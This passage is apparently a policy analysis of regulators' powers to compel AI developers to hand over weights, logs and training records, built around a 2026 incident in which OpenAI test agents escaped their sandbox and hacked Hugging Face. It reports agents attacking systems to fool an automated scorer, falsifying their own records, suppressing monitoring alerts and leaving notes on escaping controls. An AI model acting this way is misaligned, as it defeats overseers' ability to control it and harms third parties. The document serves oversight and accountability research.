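In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff. Soares reports that only 34 of them worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The office is also responsible for much more than frontier models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people as part of the rollout, but those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

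Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, suggests concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible. With outside help, a team of 38 could examine one or two models in depth each year, but not those of every developer that releases a new version every few months.

Testing on the developer's computers would avoid gathering several companies' weights in one place, where they would be an obvious target for thieves. It would also reduce the problem of distance, since most leading developers keep their models in the United States. Article 92 requires developers to provide access wherever their servers are.

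A developer's distance from the EU matters more if it refuses to comply. EU officials can't enter a data centre in Texas, and an American court is unlikely to help them. They would have to rely on fines and the threat to remove the model from the EU market. A developer with many European customers would take that threat seriously, but one that sold nothing in Europe could ignore it.

When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission might therefore hesitate to punish an American developer for withholding its weights, even if it had a good case. A narrow request for access to one model after a serious accident would be easier to defend in a trade dispute than a fine for poor paperwork.

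Developers can also challenge fines and demands for access in the EU's courts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge would not normally suspend a demand for access, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it while the case continued. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), a competition case, the EU's General Court upheld a broad demand for internal documents. While the case was pending, the court's president had allowed officials to see sensitive personal documents only in a virtual data room. A judge could easily adapt that arrangement to model weights.

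The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and the period restarts whenever it requests information or access, up to a limit of ten years. A long court case is therefore unlikely to save a developer from a fine, but evidence could be lost while the case continues.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission adopting a decision under Article 92 to demand access to a model. The furthest it is publicly known to have gone is requesting information. It says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

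## The 2026 agent intrusions: who demanded evidence and what they received

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that they were its own. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

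These intrusions were the first real test of governments' powers to obtain evidence from AI developers. By mid-November, two state attorneys general, the FTC and members of both houses of Congress had demanded information about them, and the EU AI Office had begun questioning developers. As of early December, no authority is publicly known to have received weights, training data, reward records or complete logs. Three outside researchers invited by OpenAI saw much more than any official is known to have seen, but they did not investigate the models' training.

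### Below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it did not qualify because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

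The second reason is open to doubt. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records because they expected an automated scorer to check them. Fooling OpenAI's scorer arguably counts as deceiving OpenAI, in which case the intrusion would have been reportable if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

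Snow spoke 16 days before that evidence came out, and there is no public sign that the office has changed its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### Letters from Congress

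On 31 July, Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI's response, if any, is not public.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues made a much more detailed request on 10 August. They asked OpenAI in a letter to publish its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They wanted the task prompt and scoring incentives OpenAI had given the models, as well as the models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a problem) or a detailed account of them. These items could help separate the effects of the test from those of training. The group also asked Anthropic for its logs.

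OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal duty to answer. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but individual members cannot, and the Democrats were in the minority. Their victory in the November midterm elections may give them committee chairs with subpoena power.

Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI on 31 August, and neither released its logs. OpenAI referred the members to its own publications and the outside researchers' report. It also told them it was building a system to shut down AI agents automatically, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*.

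Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, and had not released the task prompt and scoring incentives. He also objected that it had not named any law enforcement or government agency with which it had shared information. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with such authorities. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. There is no public record of either company releasing its logs since then.

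OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much of its models' raw reasoning the outside researchers could publish. Casar's follow-up letters do not include either company's reasons for refusing to release its logs. The companies could reasonably have objected that publishing the logs would help others carry out similar attacks. Letting congressional staff read them in confidence would have reduced that risk, but the members had asked for public release.

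On 8 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation. He asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested records of its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He also requested detailed internal communications and technical information by 1 October, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent him anything else, or whether he has sought a subpoena.

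### The EU's "simple request"

The EU AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August to developers of general-purpose models, including some whose agents had not broken into other companies. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Euractiv reported that the EU later asked developers to describe their security practices in detail. Their answers are not public.

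The Commission can fine developers that ignore these "simple requests" or give misleading answers, but the requests only require developers to supply information, not to give officials access to a model.

The Office also set up reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. These could make its later requests more effective, because an employee who knows which training run went wrong can tell officials what to ask for.

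Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the intrusion. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of it, and the Act exempts most testing before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not apply to that model. OpenAI notified the EU of the intrusion under the Act, which is some evidence that the Act applies, but a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

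The AI Office has a stronger basis for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. It could also ask about any model that OpenAI trained in the same environments and has since released. Fining OpenAI for the intrusion itself would be harder because it ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was the first official publicly known to use compulsory process over the intrusion. He had already joined other states in a letter to OpenAI. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), dated 20 August, gave OpenAI until 14 September to respond to 16 requests. Marshall issued it under section 8-19-9 of the state's code, part of its consumer-protection law, to find out whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had broken that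 law.

Most of the requests concern the intrusion, similar incidents and OpenAI's safety measures. Marshall also asked OpenAI to name every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of its model testing, and to produce the related documents.

The seventh request is much broader. It covers all materials relating to the pre-release model, which, read literally, includes the weights, training data, reinforcement-learning environments and reward records, though Marshall named none of them. Among the demands whose full text is public, this is the closest to a demand for a frontier model's weights.

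The subpoena's definitions support that reading because they adopt the Federal Rules of Evidence's definition of a "recording", which includes numbers recorded in any manner. OpenAI also has to produce all earlier versions of each document, which could include the checkpoints if the weights count as a document.

Marshall's delivery instructions suggest he expected emails and reports. Unless an exception applies, OpenAI must supply each document as images of letter-sized pages, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. If each page held 1,000 numbers, a model with 500 billion weights would fill 500 million pages and 500,000 folders. Databases can stay in their original format, which would suit logs and training data much better.

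OpenAI could object that a demand for everything about a model is too indefinite, even under the lenient *Morton Salt* standard. Marshall could answer by narrowing the request to specific items, such as the final weights and the reward records. OpenAI could also argue that consumer-protection law has little to do with a prototype it never sold. Marshall would reply that the prototype's behaviour bears on whether OpenAI's public claims about safety were true. What OpenAI produced, if anything, is not public.

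### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The subpoena's full text is not public. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

Bonta's complaint contains the most detailed public account of what a developer handed over under compulsion after the intrusions. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI supplied publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more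 than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked for similar figures but had not received them.

OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint gives only Bonta's side, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI complied with the subpoena.

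The lawsuit could give Bonta more evidence than the subpoena did. In a California civil case, each side can ask to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's documents and electronic data. That could plausibly include running the model, as could the similar wording in the FTC's rules. If OpenAI objected, a judge would have to decide whether that evidence was necessary to the case.

Bonta may need only the logs and internal warnings to show that OpenAI's promises about safety were misleading. Training records would be more relevant to his claim that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. They would also help a judge decide what changes to order.

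Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which it could easily afford. A judge could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it operates, which would affect the company much more.

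Bonta also relies on OpenAI's publications, including its October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. This reliance could discourage other developers from publishing similar findings. If authorities could reliably compel the same information, a company would gain less by withholding it.

### The FTC's demands

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Its 2023 demand to OpenAI was 20 pages long. The new demands sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

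On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, had warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The published accounts don't mention weights, training data or reward records, but the full demands are not public and may include some of these. What the companies have produced is not public either.

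The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. It may not need to know why the models misbehaved to bring one, but testimony could still reveal something about their training.

The FTC is also investigating METR, one of the two research groups that examined the OpenAI intrusion (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The wider investigation began before the intrusion. The researchers gave OpenAI a private report containing more than 100 extracts of the models' raw reasoning, and the FTC could use the investigation to obtain it. But obtaining the report could make developers less willing to invite researchers in, and CAISI would run the same risk by sharing what it learns.

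### What METR and Redwood Research saw

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the intrusion, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the research.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared with one another, and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' work, including their raw reasoning. They had found OpenAI's earlier selection of records incomplete, and OpenAI provided a broader one for their last visit. OpenAI's staff also answered their questions. No authority is publicly known to have received comparable evidence.

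This access produced a better explanation of the agents' aims. OpenAI had at first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Because of mistakes in the test, many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

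OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, from which almost all the agents' records came. The researchers agreed not to examine several other matters:

- earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
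- how well OpenAI had investigated the intrusion
- OpenAI's plans to prevent another one

Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. Because of these exclusions, they did not examine what managers knew and when. OpenAI has since disclosed that in late May an internal team saw agents getting unauthorised internet access, and that staff let a test continue after a security alert on 27 June.

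OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the researchers to quote 30 extracts from the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They wrote that, unless noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting researchers in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

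The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Casar criticised this reliance and the limited scope, and called the researchers "hand-picked". These are fair reasons for caution about details such as the exact number of intruding agents, but weaker reasons to doubt the main account, because the researchers could read the intruding agents' own messages about what they were doing.

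### Did training cause the intrusion?

OpenAI attributes the intrusion partly to training. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the agents built on its internal research model while they had an unintended way to communicate and reach the internet. In May, some agents received training tasks they could not complete because they could not reach the necessary files, and they began leaving notes asking other agents for help. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) traces the attack to months of misbehaviour that began in training.

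OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, according to The Next Web. Reinforcement learning can strengthen such a habit even if nobody intends it. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at difficult tasks. In 50 of them, they ask other agents for help, and 30 of those attempts succeed. Only 95 of the other 950 succeed. Attempts that involve asking for help are then six times as likely to earn a reward, so training makes asking more common, including in later tests where OpenAI has forbidden it.

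This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had some reason not to volunteer it, because it implies that the company's own methods were partly to blame. But it is more reassuring than some alternatives, because a company can close an accidental communication channel in a few days. If the same recklessness came from rewarding persistence in general, it would be much harder to remove and might be present in other models too. OpenAI describes persistence as useful but capable of making misalignment worse.

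The test conditions also contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and some tasks were impossible. The outside researchers could see the impossible tasks in the records they received, but they could not measure how much of the behaviour came from training.

An examiner could test OpenAI's explanation by running checkpoints from before and after the May incidents on the same tasks, without real internet access. If the later checkpoints were much more likely to seek unauthorised help, that would support the explanation. The reward records would show whether attempts that used such help had scored better. The strongest but least practical test would be to retrain the model without those attempts and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

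METR has called for much the same access in future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's recommendations include letting investigators run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to measure their effect.

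No outsider is publicly known to have had the access needed to confirm OpenAI's claim about training. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their inquiry. OpenAI says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but no public account describes them examining reward records. Even so, politicians have begun to rely on OpenAI's explanation. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that reinforcement learning was "the exact issue that caused" the incident.

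Anthropic told Casar's group that during the tests one of its models, Mythos 5, had recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In its September report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

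That describes the behaviour but does not establish whether training caused it. Anthropic also told the members that it had run follow-up experiments on what the models believed. In a separate letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not shared the results, and that nobody outside the company could test its assurances without the logs. Anthropic has agreed to an independent review by METR. METR would need to see the incident logs and how cautious and reckless attempts were scored during training to learn whether training made Anthropic's models reckless.

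### Demands and results

The table includes the METR and Redwood inquiry for comparison, although neither group is a public authority.

| Who sought evidence | Power | Items sought | Items known to be received |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports under SB 53 | None, because it considered the incident below the threshold | No report under SB 53 |
| Representatives Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | Voluntary request | A briefing | Not public |
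| House Democrats led by Casar, 10 August | Voluntary request | Public release of OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs; OpenAI's task prompt, scoring incentives and reasoning traces | Written replies, but no logs |
| Alabama's attorney general, 20 August | Subpoena under consumer-protection law | Documents on the intrusion and all materials on the pre-release model | Not public |
| EU AI Office, from 24 August | Information requests under Article 91 | Information about compliance; later, details of security practices | Answers not public |
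| Senator Hawley, 8 September | Voluntary request as a subcommittee chair | Internal communications, technical information and policy records | Not public |
| California's attorney general, end of September | Subpoena, followed by a lawsuit on 16 November | Full text not public; included details of known incidents | Blog posts, other public information and redacted communications, according to the complaint; also a count of more than 80 losses of control |
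| FTC, from 14 October | Civil investigative demands and demands for testimony | Documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy; executives' testimony | Not public |
| METR and Redwood Research, 29 July to 16 August | OpenAI's consent | Evidence of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration | About 1,300 agents' records and more than 70,000 messages and files; no known access to training data or reward records |

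## What developers must keep: checkpoints, datasets and training environments

An outside examiner could test OpenAI's explanation of the July intrusion by comparing checkpoints from before and after the May incidents, but only if OpenAI still has them. It is not publicly known whether it does, and no American, European or Chinese law appears to have required it to keep them. Lawmakers have mostly made developers keep documents about training rather than the models, data and software they describe. A company has a broader duty to preserve evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit or investigation, but routine deletion may have removed the best evidence by then.

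### Duties that apply before anything goes wrong

| Item | Must developers keep the item itself? | Nearest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | No express duty | A recommended Chinese standard calls for backups of models, for business continuity |
| Dataset versions | No express duty | Descriptions of the data in the EU; collection records under the same Chinese standard |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | No express duty | A description of the training process in the EU |
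| Reward records | No express duty | An EU statement of what the model is designed to optimise for |
| Training logs | No express duty | The same EU documentation |
| Deployment logs | Sometimes | Six months for network logs in China, and for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 |

The EU has the longest retention periods. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after release. The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also commits companies that sign it to keeping earlier versions of that documentation for ten years. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to keeping detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years, and information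 about serious incidents for five. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

An investigator would learn from these documents what the developer believed or was willing to write down. Ten years of paperwork on GPT-4o, for instance, could record that OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks as a reward, but nobody could measure the effect of those clicks without the models. The Code comes closest to preserving working material in its glossary, which suggests that developers can show their evaluations are reproducible by giving the AI Office the test data, code and environment. This is optional and covers material used to test a model, not the environments used to train it.

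Makers of high-risk AI systems will have firmer duties. They will have to keep technical documentation for ten years, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* shows that this duty starts only when the postponed high-risk rules do. From then on, they will also have to keep their systems' automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. The Act also requires procedures for "data retention" but lets the company choose how long to keep training data. Authorities will therefore have a right to see the datasets behind a high-risk system, but no express rule will require the company to keep them.

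New York enacted a stronger rule but repealed it before it took effect. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 still included the original bill's duty to keep repeatable test records, as the National Law Review notes, but the March 2026 amendment removed it. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, leaves only the rule on redacted passages. The state's AI office can add reporting requirements, but a rule about storing checkpoints would stretch that power.

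China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs can help officials find out who used a chatbot and when, but they don't record how the developer trained it. If an investigator learns of a problem after a year, the company may already have deleted the logs.

### When a company must stop deleting

American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Its lawyers normally issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to stop deleting certain material. For an AI developer, the hold must include switching off any software that automatically deletes old checkpoints.

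Suppose a developer's systems keep only the ten latest checkpoints. An agent it is training breaks into a hospital's network on 1 June. The developer's lawyers issue a legal hold on 20 June, but nobody tells the engineers who run the storage, and by 10 July the checkpoints from before the break-in are gone. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the developer didn't take reasonable steps to keep the checkpoints and they can't be replaced, a judge could order measures to make up for the harm to the hospital's case, such as letting the hospital tell the jury about the loss. The judge could tell the jury to assume that the checkpoints were damaging to the developer, or decide the case against it, only if the developer had meant to deprive the hospital of the evidence.

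This rule gives careless companies a fair amount of protection. A developer that lost its checkpoints through poor record-keeping might be better off than one that kept them and had to reveal that it had rewarded reckless behaviour.

Deliberately destroying records is far riskier. Congress passed section 1519 of Title 18 in 2002, after Enron's auditor shredded documents about the company. Under it, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The law applies even before an investigation begins, if the person acted anticipating one.

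Section 1519 probably covers model weights. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a fisherman's conviction under that section for throwing undersized fish overboard. Four of the five justices in the majority read "tangible object" to mean something used to record or preserve information. A drive full of checkpoints fits that definition.

Intent would be harder to prove. An engineer who deletes old checkpoints to free up space commits no crime under section 1519, even if the checkpoints turn out to be the only evidence of what went wrong. The section also covers only matters within federal jurisdiction, so it would not protect a purely state investigation.

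### The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material about the Hugging Face intrusion. The categories include earlier intrusions, employees' safety concerns, and notes an agent reportedly left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of hacking evaluation that led to the intrusion.

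The letter does not mention weights, checkpoints or datasets. Its third category, "all materials relating in any way" to the pre-release model, is as broad as the matching request in Alabama's later subpoena. The letter has no equivalent category for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model's training records would be covered only if they related to the intrusion or another listed subject. An engineer told to preserve "materials" might save emails but not think to disable the script that deletes checkpoints.

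The letter was not binding by itself. The attorneys general cited no law requiring OpenAI to comply, and warned only that it could face sanctions over lost evidence "if litigation were to ensue". The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* calls such a notice the standard first step before litigation. In practice, the letter made it very hard for OpenAI to argue later that it had not foreseen a lawsuit.

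OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had probably begun by 21 July, when it acknowledged that the agents were its own. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI by then, so anyone who destroyed logs to hinder that investigation would have risked prosecution under section 1519. California's lawyers could cite the letter in their own lawsuit to show what OpenAI knew in early August, even though California did not sign it.

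At least some of the evidence survived, because the METR and Redwood researchers received agents' records from July during their visits. It is less certain that the May checkpoints survived. OpenAI may have had no reason to foresee a lawsuit between May and July, in which case it could lawfully have deleted them during that time.

Later in August, Alabama's Attorney General turned the request into a legal demand by issuing a subpoena for "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information". The coalition had used much the same phrase.

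### The Commission's order to X

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission barred X from deleting "all internal documents and data relating to Grok" before the year was over. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates the earlier order to January 2025.

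X had to comply because Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission make a very large platform or search engine retain any documents the Commission considers necessary to assess compliance. Article 74, which Prighter also reproduces, allows a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual turnover if a company intentionally or negligently disobeys. The Commission can issue such an order before opening a case. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive and notes that no investigation had begun. The Commission opened its Grok case 18 days later. Agence Europe's *European Commission orders TikTok to retain all data relating to Romanian elections* reported that in December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to "freeze and retain" data on risks to elections.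 It opened a formal case 12 days after that order.

The order's scope is uncertain. "All internal documents and data relating to Grok" seems broad enough to cover weights and reward records, but Article 72 mentions only documents, and X could argue that a checkpoint isn't a document. The Commission also addressed the order to X, although xAI trains the model. The text of the order does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission dealt with either problem.

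The retention order expires on 31 December, and the Commission has not publicly extended it. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the investigation as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. If the Commission lets the order lapse while the case is open, X's duty to keep the records will become much less clear.

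The Commission could now send OpenAI a similar order about ChatGPT, which it designated a very large search engine in August, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). But it would have to connect the order to ChatGPT's duties under the Digital Services Act, which would be difficult if the order concerned a research model that nobody outside OpenAI has used. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no comparable power, and the Commission's July regulation does not expressly add one.

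### What storage would cost

Developers sometimes have good reasons to delete old checkpoints, but the price of storage is not a very strong one. Take a model with one trillion weights. At 2 bytes each, the finished model fills 2 terabytes:

10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes

To resume training from a checkpoint, a developer needs more than the weights. For each weight, it typically keeps a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages, which the training software uses to calculate how far to adjust the weight. These take 12 bytes per weight, or 16 if the developer also stores the working copy and the latest proposed adjustment, at 2 bytes each.

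Amazon's long-standing US list prices are about $23 per terabyte a month for standard cloud storage and $1 for its cheapest archive, from which retrieval can take hours or days. Ignoring volume discounts, a developer would pay:

| What it keeps | Size | Archive, per year | Standard storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | 2 TB | $24 | $552 |
| Weights from 100 checkpoints | 200 TB | $2,400 | $55,200 |
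| Full training state from 100 checkpoints, at 12 bytes | 1,200 TB | $14,400 | $331,200 |
| Full training state from 100 checkpoints, at 16 bytes | 1,600 TB | $19,200 | $441,600 |

Even the most expensive option would cost, per year, about 0.3% of the price of the $140 million training run in the earlier Defense Production Act example. Developers also run many experiments that never become products. Keeping 100 full checkpoints from each of 50 such runs would cost about $22 million a year in standard storage, or just under $1 million a year in the archive. Strong security, spare copies and staff would add to these costs.

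Text datasets need relatively little storage. At roughly 4 bytes per token, the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model would fill about 62 terabytes. Video would take far more space. Reward scores take up almost none, so a developer would struggle to justify deleting them to save on storage costs.

### Why a training environment is harder to keep than a model

An examiner with suitable software and chips can run a saved file of weights years later, but a reinforcement-learning environment may stop working even if the developer saves every file it owns.

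The customer-service agent in the earlier refunds example might have trained in a simulated shop. One language model played the customers and another scored the agent's answers, while a payment company's test service confirmed each refund. Two years later, the payment company has redesigned its service and the scoring model's supplier has withdrawn the model. The developer still has its own code but can no longer show an examiner how the environment would have scored a false claim that a refund had gone through.

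The developer could save the outside services' replies during training and play them back later. That works well for checking a score the agent received at the time, but less well for testing a different checkpoint, which may send the payment service a request that the original agent never sent. The developer could instead build a stand-in for the service, though the examiner would then have to trust that it behaved like the real one.

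For many investigations, records of the agent's attempts would be an acceptable substitute. Storing 100 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each as text would take about 8 terabytes. Investigators could use these records and the scores to check whether false claims had earned higher rewards, even if nobody could run the shop again.

### Theft, privacy and selective retention

Every stored copy of a model could be stolen. The Code of Practice requires developers to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*, so a duty to keep checkpoints would also prolong the duty to guard them. The risk of theft is a serious objection to such a duty for unreleased models with strong hacking abilities, which could be more dangerous than the public version because they may lack its safety training.

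Sealed retention would reduce the risk. The developer could encrypt the checkpoints, store them offline and split the key with an independent custodian, so that neither could open them alone. It could also give a regulator a hash of each file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the contents. If the regulator later examined a file, it could use the hash to check that the file was unchanged, without having held the model in the meantime. Somebody would still need to check that the developer had sealed the right model, because a hash can't prove that.

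Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs and user data than to keeping reward scores. European law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. It makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, but a developer can't keep every conversation forever in case somebody sues. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn. An order covering only a sample of conversations, with names removed, would have intruded on far fewer people.

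Datasets can also contain material that a developer cannot lawfully keep, such as child abuse images or data covered by an FTC deletion order. The developer can still record where each such item came from, when it removed the item and which models had already been trained on it.

Selective retention would address much of the concern about cost and security. A developer could keep the weights from 90 checkpoints and the full training state from another 10, which would take 340 terabytes and cost about $4,080 a year in archival storage. The developer would need the full state only for checkpoints from which an examiner might want to restart training with a different reward.

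A developer might keep only the records that make it look careful. A retention schedule fixed before training would help prevent this, especially if it required a checkpoint before and after every change to the rewards. The schedule would also have to cover models that the developer tested but never released. A rule that covered only released versions would have let OpenAI delete the candidate models that could confirm its account of the GPT-4o update.

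## Proposed laws that would compel weights, data or inspection

A bill in the US Senate would make developers of the largest AI models hand over weights, training data and code on request, and would fine them at least $1 million for each day they refuse. Congress has not passed it. Most later American proposals would give outside auditors or evaluators, rather than officials, access, and none is known to require developers to keep old checkpoints.

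### What the Energy Department could demand

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide the materials needed for the programme, including code, training data, "model weights or other adjustable parameters" and detailed information about the training.

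This wording would end the argument over whether weights count as "property" or "writings". Reward records would fit under training data or information about training. It is less certain that checkpoints would be covered, because a developer could read a system's weights to mean only the final ones.

The programme would mainly measure how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes deceiving its designers or breaking their rules. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, officials could therefore ask for reward records to judge whether the developer's next model might do the same. But the bill doesn't require developers to report incidents, so officials would have to learn of the intrusion some other way.

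The bill would also apply to models that no customer has used. It covers a developer that is only "taking steps to initiate a training run", provided the system is for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company would find it hard to argue that an in-house research model has nothing to do with commerce if the model wrote code for the company's products.

A developer that refused for a year would owe at least $365 million, and the bill sets no maximum. The developer also could not release the model until it complied. However, a developer that had deleted its checkpoints before the department asked for them would not have violated the bill. A short clause requiring developers to keep the listed materials would fix this.

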